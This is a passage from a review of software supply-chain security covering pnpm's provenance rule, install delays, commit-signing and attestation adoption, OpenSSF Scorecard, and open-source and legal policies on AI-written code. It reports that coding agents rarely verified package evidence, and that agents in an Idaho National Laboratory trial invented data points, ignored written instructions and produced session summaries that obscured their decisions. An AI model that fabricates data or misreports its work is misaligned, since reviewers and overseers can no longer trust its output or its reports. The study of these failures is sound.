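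Pins do not replace pnpm's rule, because they skip releases with no signature. None of the reconstructed malicious releases had a keyless signature, so a pin on the signer would have caught none of them. A pin on the npm account would not have helped much either, since the attackers published through accounts that had published before.

### Waiting a day

Delaying the installation of new releases requires no evidence from the publisher. The 41 reconstructed malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and an installer that refused releases less than a day old would have blocked 36 of them. A seven-day delay would have blocked 40. pnpm's rule flags all five releases that outlasted the one-day delay, so combining the rule with that delay would have stopped all 41, provided the attackers added no evidence.

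People may have noticed these well-documented attacks unusually quickly. Of all the malicious versions in the npm advisories, 76% had an advisory within a day and 83% within a week. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed the package, so delaying installation may stop more attacks than those figures suggest.

pnpm's default delay is weaker than the one in this test, because pnpm will install a newer release if no older one fits the project's requirements. Developers who set the delay themselves get the strict version. npm has had a similar option since February 2026, but it is off by default, according to Robert. pip users can also set a delay in days, as PyPA's *Announcement* of pip 26.1 explains.

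Some projects accidentally combine the delay and the rule in a way that leaves the rule with no releases to check. pnpm can exempt releases above a chosen age from its rule. If that age and the delay are both one day, pnpm refuses every release young enough for the rule to check. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mistake in 157 of the 588 public projects that used both settings.

### Whether AI assistants check before installing

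Coding agents now install many packages themselves, and they could check signatures and attestations even when the installer does not. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether they do, using six research programs, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing.

Shan made nine copies of each program. One was unmodified. Others contained a signed release, a build attestation, a list of the software's components, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong signer, and one had project files that contradicted each other. Assistants running on three models had to install the copies in 1,920 trials from 30 August to 3 September 2026. Shan scored the assistants on the files they opened and the commands they ran, not on their accounts of what they had done.

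| Model | Trials | Opened the evidence before deciding to install | Ran a command to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |

The overall rate of 0.5% is low partly because Qwen, the model used in most of the trials, usually finished in two steps and hardly looked at the project. Without Qwen, the rate is still only 1.25%. More capable models did no better. In 194 further trials with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, one assistant opened the evidence and none verified it. Since no assistant ran a check, none could have discovered that a signature came from the wrong signer.

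In half of the main trials, the assistant had to request approval before each command, and this did not lead to more checking. But a script granted every request, so the experiment does not show what a human approver would have done.

The assistants worked without internet access and installed from a local copy, so they could not consult Sigstore's log. Shan also used one fixed prompt for each set-up. Explicitly telling the assistants to verify the package might have changed the results, but a developer who knows to do that could also have the installer or the agent's software run the check every time. Shan recommends building the check into the software that runs the agent.

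### Blocking attacks without blocking fixes

Strict checks can also block urgent fixes. On 29 April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, a package that generates unique identifiers, released a security fix for three older release lines. Two of the releases came from the project's registered workflow, and pnpm accepted them. A maintainer had published the third, 13.0.1, by hand, so pnpm blocked it. The rule kept that line's users from getting the fix for five days, until the maintainers released it again through the workflow on 4 May and pnpm accepted it.

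One pnpm user proposed comparing each release only with earlier ones in the same release line, which would have allowed both semver 6.3.1 and uuid 13.0.1. A pnpm maintainer objected that an attacker can publish in any line, and the axios attack supports this. Axios's maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand, and the attacker then published 0.30.4 from the same account. Neither release had provenance, so pnpm's rule cannot distinguish them, and comparing within each line would allow both.

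Exempting releases more than a year old removes all 16 failures among popular packages, including those caused by semver 6.3.1. But the exemption doesn't help with a fix that a maintainer publishes by hand today, when users need it most. A delay also holds back urgent fixes. If the upload library's maintainers restored the missing path check in version 2.4.2, a strict one-day delay would leave websites vulnerable for another day, while attackers could see from the public fix where the flaw was.

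Developers can make an exception for a blocked release after reviewing it. *Trust policy downgrades*, in the documentation for aube, another npm-package installer, recommends comparing the release with its source, inspecting its files and checking whether the project has reported a compromised account. The exception should cover only the reviewed version, because a developer who exempted all of axios to get 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4.

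aube itself turns the rule on by default but exempts 12 whole packages that often trigger it. One is eslint-config-prettier, which attackers compromised in 2025. pnpm's rule would have flagged all four of the malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, but aube's exemption would let a similar attack through.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that maintainers tell the registry which workflows may publish each release line, and whether people may also publish by hand. The registry could then refuse other uploads before anyone installs them. Maintainers who allowed no manual releases would have to send even urgent backports through the workflow. This is reasonable if the workflow is reliable, and it would remove much of the conflict between security and quick repairs. A single new 6.x release from semver's registered workflow could clear most of the failures among popular packages in the study.

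## How widely the controls are used

Estimates of how many projects use these controls differ several-fold, mainly because researchers count different things. Suppose that Dana has no signing key and merges the upload patch with GitHub's merge button. GitHub signs the merge commit with its own key, and a researcher who counts signed commits includes it, although Dana has never signed anything. Each method can mislead in its own way:

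| Method | What researchers count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a commit archive | Signatures and AI labels in stored commits | Platforms sign for their users, and merging can remove signatures and labels |
| Querying a hosting platform | Commits that the platform has verified | Some bots look like people, and some settings are private |
| Reading registry records | Packages or uploads with evidence | The result depends on which packages and releases the researcher includes |
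| Running OpenSSF Scorecard | Practices visible from outside a project | One overall score can hide a missing practice |
| Asking developers | What people say they do | Careful developers may be more likely to answer, and people may overstate their care |

### Signatures on 5.87 billion commits

Mockus searched 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, an archive of public repositories, and found signatures on 1.03 billion of them, or 17.59%. The search did not check whether the signatures were valid.

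To see who controlled the keys, Mockus linked each PGP key to every author name on the commits signed with it. A key has one link if a developer always signs under the same name, while a platform's key has a link for every user it signs for.

| Key | Links to author names | Share of links |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's key for web edits and merges | 30,440,944 | 67.8% |
| A second platform key | 12,592,731 | 28.1% |
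| The other 586,009 keys | 1,837,402 | 4.1% |

Two platform keys therefore account for 95.9% of the links. Mockus treated keys with many author names as shared, using a threshold of 50, and combined names that seemed to belong to the same person. The resulting 62.6 million authors fell into three groups:

- 49.0% had no signed commits.
- 50.3% appeared only on commits that a platform had signed.
- 0.74% had a personal signing key.

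Only about one in 69 authors with at least one signed commit had a personal key, so the 17.59% is a poor measure of how many people sign their own work. The 95.9% is a share of links, not of signed commits. Someone who signs 10,000 commits under one name adds one link, and so does someone who makes a single edit on GitHub's website. The platforms' share of signed commits could therefore be much lower than 95.9%.

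The 0.74% figure is also uncertain. It omits people who sign only with SSH keys, but includes keys that small teams share. Mockus searched a widely used key server for the public keys for 398 randomly chosen personal keys. Only 78 were there, and 39 of those listed an email address that matched the commit author's.

### Popular projects on GitHub

Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues tried to exclude platform signatures before counting signed commits. They downloaded 869,437 commits from the main branches of 60 popular GitHub projects, covering April 2020 to December 2024. GitHub had verified 33.27% of them. After the researchers removed commits made by bots or on GitHub's website, 399,520 remained, of which 9.65% had a valid signature. In React's repository, which holds a library for building web interfaces, the number of verified commits fell from 4,320 to 2.

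The exclusion also removed unsigned commits from the total. As a share of all 869,437 commits, the personally signed ones were only 4.4%.

Signing varied by field. Developers had signed 28.35% of the remaining commits in security projects, 12.77% in web development, 5.95% in databases and 2.55% in machine learning. The rate rose after GitHub introduced vigilant mode in April 2021, but in three of the four fields it began falling in 2023.

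GitHub's data listed the bot that merges changes for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as a person, so the researchers checked the most active accounts by hand and may have missed less active bots. The data also didn't show who used vigilant mode. Because the researchers looked only at main branches, squash merging would have hidden some personal signatures.

The 9.65% and Mockus's 0.74% are compatible. The 9.65% is a share of commits in 60 popular projects, and a few prolific signers can raise it. Mockus's figure is a share of authors across a vast archive, including many who made only a few commits.

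### How Scorecard combines its checks

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free program that checks a repository for 18 security practices. It scores each practice from 0 to 10, or −1 if the evidence is inconclusive, and combines the scores in an average that gives more weight to checks for more serious risks (Zahan and Williams, 2025, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*).

This simplified example for the upload library has six checks. The weights are 10 for a critical risk, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The average leaves out inconclusive results.

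| Check | Risk | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous workflows | Critical | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Code review | High | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch protection | High | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Static analysis | Medium | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Licence | Low | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Signed releases | High | 7.5 | Inconclusive | Left out |

The overall score is 175 ÷ 32.5, or about 5.4. A second library with perfect scores for review and branch protection, but zeros for the other three checks, would get 150 ÷ 32.5, or about 4.6. The first library scores higher even though nobody reviews its changes, so a user who cares about approval should look at the separate checks.

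Scorecard checks often give inconclusive results. The check for signed releases was inconclusive for 97.7% of the npm projects that Zahan and Williams examined, because Scorecard looks for releases on GitHub while most developers publish through a registry. Scorecard also used to give projects with no workflows the top score for safe workflows. It now gives them −1, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

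Scorecard inspects only the default branch and branches used for releases, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022). With GitHub's older branch protection rules, an outsider can't see whether the rules apply to administrators or whether a new commit cancels earlier approvals. Two projects can therefore look equally well protected even if an administrator of one can merge unreviewed code.

### Branch protection and code review

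Zahan and Williams collected Scorecard results for 146,951 npm projects. Only 14% scored above zero for branch protection and 24% for code review. About 90% scored 3.6 or less overall.

These projects are a filtered sample of npm packages, not the most popular ones. The researchers started with 2.1 million packages and kept each one that was the only package in its GitHub repository, depended on at least one other package and had at least one package depending on it. This excludes many abandoned experiments, but also large projects that keep several packages in one repository.

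The share of projects that require approval is probably below 14%, because a project can score above zero for a weaker rule, such as one against deleting the branch. At least 10% of the projects had some code review but no branch protection that Scorecard could detect. They may review changes by habit, in which case someone in a hurry or an attacker with write access could skip the review.

In 2022, about 10% of packages on npm and about 10% on PyPI passed the branch protection check, and 30% on npm and 34% on PyPI had code review, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard*. The samples differ too much to show a trend. The paper also cites a study of package updates, in which the median share of code that had been reviewed was 27.2%, and 52.5% of updates were only partly reviewed. The share of code reviewed in each update is closer to what users need to know, because a project that reviews most changes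 can still release an unreviewed one.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

Adoption figures from package registries range from 2% to 43%, depending on what the researcher counts. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing. Their uploads made up over 20% of the files that PyPI received in 2025, and 17% of all uploads included an attestation. Counting uploads gives more weight to projects that release often or publish many files per release.

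Other counts cover only popular packages. When PyPI made attestations generally available in November 2024, just over 5% of its 360 most-downloaded projects already published them, according to Sigstore. *I audited the top 50 npm packages*, a blog post from April 2026, found that 6 of the 50 most-downloaded packages had provenance on their latest release. Two of the six share a release pipeline.

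Attestation rates among popular packages can be low because many are small, finished tools that rarely need a release. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, which tracks the top 360 PyPI packages, and *Are we attested yet?*, which tracks the top 500 on npm, separate out packages whose last release predates attestations. But they consider only the latest release, so semver counts as having provenance even though version 6.3.1, which many build tools still install, has none.

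Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of every package in four registries for provenance. Santos-Grueiro sampled regularly released packages and checked whether any release since April 2024 had provenance. This method gives a much higher rate than Solarin's.

| Registry | Evidence | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Trusted publishing | Over 20% | All files uploaded in 2025 |
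| PyPI | Attestation | 17% | All files uploaded in 2025 |
| PyPI | Attestation | Just over 5% | The 360 most-downloaded projects, November 2024 |
| npm | Provenance | 12% | The 50 most-downloaded packages, April 2026 |
| npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems | Attestation or record of trusted publishing | 2.0% to 6.6% | All packages, latest release, 2026 |
| npm | Provenance | 43% | Packages that release regularly, any release |
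| PyPI | Attestation | 40% | Packages that release regularly, any release |

None of these figures is weighted by downloads, so they do not show what share of installations involve a package with provenance.

Publishing evidence is also different from checking it. In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's rule against weaker evidence, and 994 of them had made an exception for semver 6.3.1. The search could not count companies' private projects.

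### Why developers do not adopt the controls

There is less evidence on why projects do or do not use these controls than on how many use them. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that found the main obstacles were complex implementation and unclear communication. People who file such issues have already tried or considered SLSA, so the study could not cover developers who have never heard of it or see no benefit in it.

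Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues suggest several reasons why developers don't sign commits, though they did not survey developers. Setting up a key takes several technical steps, and a developer with three computers may need three keys. Neither GitHub nor most projects press developers to sign. GitHub's vigilant mode may also discourage them, because it flags their old unsigned commits.

Software can remove some of this work. Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues found that GitKraken, a graphical program for Git, could create a PGP key from a passphrase and the user's profile. GitHub Desktop did not have this feature, so users had to configure Git themselves.

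Defaults seem to matter even more. Nesbitt notes that, according to RubyGems' guide, developers rarely use its older signing scheme, which requires them to manage certificates. On PyPI, by contrast, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub component produce attestations automatically. That default therefore largely explains PyPI's 17%, just as GitHub's automatic signing produced most of the signed authors in Mockus's archive. In April 2026, RubyGems' developers also approved automatic attestations for packages published from GitHub.

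Automatically generated evidence is still useful because a verifier can check it even if the maintainer gave it little thought. But it is a weaker sign that the maintainer is careful in other ways, so an attestation should not replace information about code review.

### Whether adopting projects are safer

Zahan and Williams also found that projects with higher Scorecard scores had fewer known, unfixed vulnerabilities in their code and dependencies. The result held when they compared high-scoring and low-scoring projects of similar age, size and popularity, with similar numbers of contributors and dependencies.

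Part of this link may come from how the score is calculated. The paper describes the overall score as an average of all 18 checks, one of which is for unfixed vulnerabilities. A project with fewer vulnerabilities would therefore score higher even if the other practices had no effect.

The results for separate practices avoid this problem, but are mixed. In the matched comparisons, projects with better branch protection had fewer known vulnerabilities, but projects with more code review had more. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. That could explain more known vulnerabilities in a project's own code, but the count also includes vulnerabilities in its dependencies, which reviewers usually don't examine.

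In a smaller group of about 22,000 packages, higher-scoring projects also took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. The average time was nearly three years. Larger and newer projects with higher scores were faster, while smaller and older ones were slower, perhaps because the extra procedures take up scarce time.

Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences. A team with a security specialist and paid maintainers is more likely both to protect its main branch and to fix vulnerabilities, and the branch protection rule itself may contribute little to the fixes. The data also come from a single point in time, so some projects may have adopted a practice only after a serious vulnerability.

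Such differences between projects can be large. In the rebuilding experiment by Solarin and colleagues, the program's success rate on PyPI was 39.9 percentage points higher for packages with provenance than for those without it, even when the program ignored provenance.

Evidence about actual compromises is even harder to interpret. In Santos-Grueiro's census of attacked npm packages, 17.5% had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. Packages with these controls therefore look more likely to be attacked when the baseline is all packages (2.0% to 6.6%), but less likely when it is regularly updated npm packages (43%). Neither comparison is fair, because attackers prefer packages that people use, and those packages also differ in how often they release.

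Attestations can help investigators after an attack even if they don't prevent it. When attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, in December 2024, the first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. A later batch had none, because the attackers uploaded it with a leaked token. Nesbitt reports that this difference let investigators tell the two kinds of release apart.

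A better test of prevention would compare projects before and after a platform changes a default for everyone. The change would not be limited to careful projects that opted in, so a drop in compromises there but not in similar projects elsewhere would be much stronger evidence that the control works.

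## Policies of projects, companies and regulators

The project's rules, Dana's employer and sometimes the law determine whether Dana may use an agent and who must check the result. Most open-source projects have no AI rule. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies for contributors in 118. Of these, 92 (78%) allowed AI and 26 (22%) discouraged it.

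RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* found 72 formal policies among 87 larger organisations. Most of the policies allowed AI under conditions. Complete bans were concentrated in low-level system software, where reviewers have the least time.

### Bans

On 2 December 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks these policies, listed 30 projects with bans. The site lists only projects that have at least 5,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) or are widely used infrastructure, such as a major library. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes this rule and reports that 24 of the 221 projects listed on 20 November, or about 11%, had bans.

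On 11 November, Open Source Says No listed 22 bans, eight more than three weeks earlier. The site adds existing policies as it finds them or as readers suggest them, so some of those eight bans may predate the three weeks.

The bans vary in scope. The video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI in any kind of contribution, including bug reports and translations. The programming language Zig bans it in patches and issues. pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, refuses only work "created substantially" by AI.

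The QEMU project, which develops software that imitates computer hardware, bans AI-generated code because of "difficult legal questions and risks", according to its *define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*. Contributors must sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, and they can do so honestly only if they understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit. The project holds that nobody can credibly claim to understand this for a model's output. The Linux kernel project uses the same certificate but lets a person sign it for AI-assisted code.

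Maintainers of the photo manager immich find that generated code needs a lot of back-and-forth, which they call "a very inefficient use of our time". The Godot Foundation, the organisation behind the Godot game engine, explains in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) that reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching a possible future maintainer. It is harder to justify giving up free time to write feedback when the feedback goes to a machine.

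Maintainers enforce these bans mainly by judgement. QEMU declines contributions "believed to" contain AI output. recursion-context, a small PHP library, bans people who submit largely AI-generated pull requests. *How to contribute*, the guide for the social network wafrn, says that its ban "works based on trust". No detector can reliably identify a short AI-written patch, so a ban mostly stops contributors who are honest or careless.

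### Bans that projects are reconsidering

QEMU allows exceptions to its policy on AI-generated code. According to Bonzini, in *docs/code-provenance*, a contributor explains what they want to use AI for and agrees with the project on why they can still credibly sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin. An exception means the project finds the argument reasonable, but it doesn't settle the copyright question.

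In May 2026, Bonzini's *docs/devel* patch (2026) proposed relaxing QEMU's ban on AI-generated contributions. Bonzini argued that a complete ban was easy to maintain while models rarely produced usable code, but has become harder to justify as they improve. Contributors would add an `AI-used-for:` trailer with values such as `code`, `tests` or `docs`, and would not have to name the model, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*.

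According to an earlier version of the patch, the unusual name also serves as a check that the author has read the policy. Someone whose tool automatically adds the more common `Assisted-by` would reveal that they hadn't. Open Source Says No still listed QEMU's ban when it checked the policy in October.

*Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports that Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban on AI-generated code in November with a policy of reducing such code and allowing it when necessary. *Add QEP428*, by nyalldawson, proposes a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS, following a discussion in September.

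### Disclosure and a responsible person

Conditional policies usually ask contributors to disclose AI use, to take responsibility for the code, or both. Hora and Robbes found that 60 of the 118 policies required disclosure and 88 required a human in the loop. The first figure is somewhat high because it includes Electron, a framework for desktop programs, which only "encourages" disclosure and says it does not use the information to police tools.

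Ghostty, a terminal program, has one of the stricter policies. Contributors must name the AI tool they used, describe how much it did, and be able to explain their changes without AI help. The last requirement could help with the upload patch, because a reviewer who asked Dana why the path check was removed might expose the mistake before the merge.

The installer uv requires a person to understand any AI-generated work in a contribution, and it does not accept contributions from autonomous agents. Its developers cite the "foundational nature" of their projects, since a mistake in uv can affect many other programs. They hold contributors responsible for what they publish and themselves responsible for what they merge, so they enforce this policy through ordinary review.

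The project behind FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, encourages contributors to use any tools they like but expects "meaningful human intervention". It may close AI-generated pull requests and block the accounts that sent them. The security organisation OWASP can close or delete contributions to its Cheat Sheet Series that do not declare AI use.

When a disclosure rule uses words such as "significant" or "meaningful", contributors have to decide whether it applies. For example, an agent's four-line change to a 50,000-line project is tiny relative to the project but entirely generated. A project could avoid this problem by asking whether a person or an agent wrote the first version of each changed function.

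Other policies emphasize understanding of the code. OpenInfra, a foundation for open-source infrastructure software, encourages contributors to be open about the tools they use and requires the people who propose, review and maintain a contribution to understand it. The digital rights group EFF now requires contributors to understand the code they submit.

AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template policy published in September, forbids all notes about AI. Contributors may use any tool privately, but they must write every description and comment themselves and be able to explain every line. Maintainers may close anything they believe a machine wrote without explaining in detail, and the template includes an advance apology for mistakes. The ban on notes deprives reviewers of the information a label would give, but it also keeps honest contributors from attracting suspicion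 by adding one.

### Open acceptance

A few projects treat AI like any other tool. ClickHouse, a database project, compares AI to a keyboard in its policy and does not require disclosure. The developers of goose, a coding agent from the payments company Block, think it would be odd for a contributor not to have used AI. Hora and Robbes found only four policies that explicitly waived disclosure. Many more policies welcome AI, but most of those also ask for disclosure or human review.

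The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* takes a similar position for the foundation's projects. Developers should write and review AI-generated code the same way as other code, but contributors should check that the AI tool's terms allow them to submit its output. Open acceptance relies entirely on review and testing. It needs little enforcement because a project never has to determine who wrote a patch.

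### Limits on who may contribute

Some projects limit who can submit work instead of which tools they use. Chiang describes how GitHub added the following controls in 2026:

| Date | What maintainers can do |
|---|---|
| By 12 February | Accept pull requests only from collaborators, people the project has given access, or turn pull requests off |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once |
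| 29 June | Accept issues only from collaborators |
| 28 October | Exempt older accounts, or people with enough merged pull requests, from the limit |

A limit of three pull requests per account would have stopped the account that sent Apache DataFusion 12 in under three hours, unless it had opened them as drafts, which are exempt. The platform can enforce the limit exactly because it only has to count pull requests, but it cannot detect whether one person is using several accounts.

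Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but do little for security, because attackers mostly use accounts that a project already trusts. GHAPPIER fits this argument. However, the TanStack attack began with an outsider's pull request, and the Cline attacker put a command in an issue's title. Accepting pull requests or issues only from collaborators would have closed those routes, but people who do not write code would lose their main way to report a bug.

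curl found another way to save reviewers' time. Its maintainers do not look at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated jobs, and its lead developer reports that pull requests have not been a problem. False vulnerability reports were. The share of reports to its reward programme that proved real fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, and curl ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent them.

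### Company rules

Companies publish rules for outside contributors to their open-source projects, but those rules do not necessarily apply to the companies' own products. Microsoft's TypeScript accepts AI-assisted pull requests and asks contributors to disclose that they used AI. GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of tools for planning software, requires disclosure in both issues and pull requests. Meta's Docusaurus, which builds documentation websites, asks contributors to be able to explain every line and to indicate when AI wrote a "significant portion".

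Press reports describe Amazon's best-known internal rule on AI-assisted code. In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping website, a senior vice president wrote to engineers about the site's poor reliability. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing an email obtained by the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) describes the rule more loosely, as requiring more senior engineers to sign off.

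The reasons for Amazon's sign-off requirement are disputed. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a "trend of incidents" and described safeguards as "not yet fully established". According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code did not cause it.

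A sign-off rule also depends on knowing which changes involved AI. A company can check this better than an open-source project because it can record which tools its employees use. But if agents help with most changes, the rule sends most of the junior engineers' work to a small group, whose members may start approving it without reading it.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that runs before software starts on the company's internal systems and confirms that the software came from reviewed code and a verifiable build. Each service has its own policy, so teams can set stricter requirements for sensitive programs. A policy that requires review would block unreviewed code even if it had been merged automatically, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

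### Software for nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineering has long had rules about who may check whose work. NQA-1, a quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, requires someone other than the originator to verify software. The standard has about 150 requirements for software and applies them more strictly where safety depends on the program.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) treats the person who directs an agent as the author, however much of the code the agent writes. Another person must therefore verify the code, and an AI reviewer is not sufficient. If the agent counted as the originator, the person who prompted it could verify the result alone. GitHub and GitLab similarly do not accept the approval of the person who requested the change as enough on its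 own.

Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried their framework on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion reactors. Contributors had to link each change to an issue, record the AI's role in the commit and store the agent's session log in the repository.

In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a published model but left out a term that was ambiguous in the original paper, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium. Automated checks alone did not reveal the error, but a human reviewer found it. In the second trial, another agent invented some data points while reading values from a graph, without indicating any uncertainty.

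The first result supports using a reviewer who can reason beyond the agent's source. The trials are small, and the framework is the laboratory's own interpretation, not a regulator's decision. NQA-1 is not required for fusion software.

The agents sometimes ignored written instructions during long sessions. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing essential rules with a script that runs before each commit (a Git hook) and blocking agents from merging into protected branches. A developer can skip a local hook with one option, so a project should repeat the check on its server. The session logs also need care because AI-written summaries of them left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

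### Legal and procurement requirements

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024. Its duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies from 11 September 2026, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers will have to list at least their product's direct dependencies in a machine-readable file, check third-party components with due care, and regularly test and review the product's security. The Act doesn't require signed build provenance or a second person's approval for each change. It also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If the upload library is a volunteer project, a company that sells a product containing it is responsible for checking it.

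The US Secure Software Development Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the current version, 1.1, in February 2022. It recommends keeping and sharing provenance data for every component of a release. Each organisation decides whether people review the code, tools analyse it, or both. A company could therefore follow the framework without meeting SLSA's two-person rule for source code.

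Federal purchasing rules made parts of the framework close to compulsory for a time. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to get signed statements from software suppliers that they followed the framework's practices. In January 2026, the office withdrew that instruction in memorandum M-26-05 and let each agency set requirements according to its own risks. Agencies can still ask for these statements.

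None of the three sets a separate standard for AI-written code. SP 800-218A, a 2024 NIST supplement for developers of AI models, explicitly makes no distinction between human-written and AI-generated source code, because developers should check all code before using it. A supplier is therefore as responsible for a vulnerability that an agent introduced as for one that a person introduced.

### What each policy can verify

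| Policy | What someone can check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI code | Whether a patch has an AI label or obvious signs of AI | That unlabelled code is human work |
| Disclosure | Whether a label is present and correctly formatted | That it is true and complete |
| Duty to understand the code | Whether the contributor can answer questions about it | That an AI did not supply the answers |
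| Limit on open pull requests | The number from each account | That each person uses one account |
| Senior sign-off | Whether a senior engineer's account approved the change | That the engineer read it, and that the author declared AI use |
| Verification by another person | Whether the author and reviewer used different accounts | That the reviewer was independent and competent |
| List of components | Whether the listed components match those in the product | That the supplier checked them carefully |
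| Supplier's signed statement | Whether the supplier signed it | That the supplier follows the stated practices |

QEMU's *Code provenance* requires a sign-off line on every commit. A script can reject any commit without one, but it cannot confirm that the sign-off is true.

Policies are easier to enforce when they do not depend on whether AI wrote the code. For every contribution, a project can require review by a second person, passing tests and an explanation of each deleted security check. Dana would then face the same questions about the upload patch whether or not it was labeled as AI-generated.
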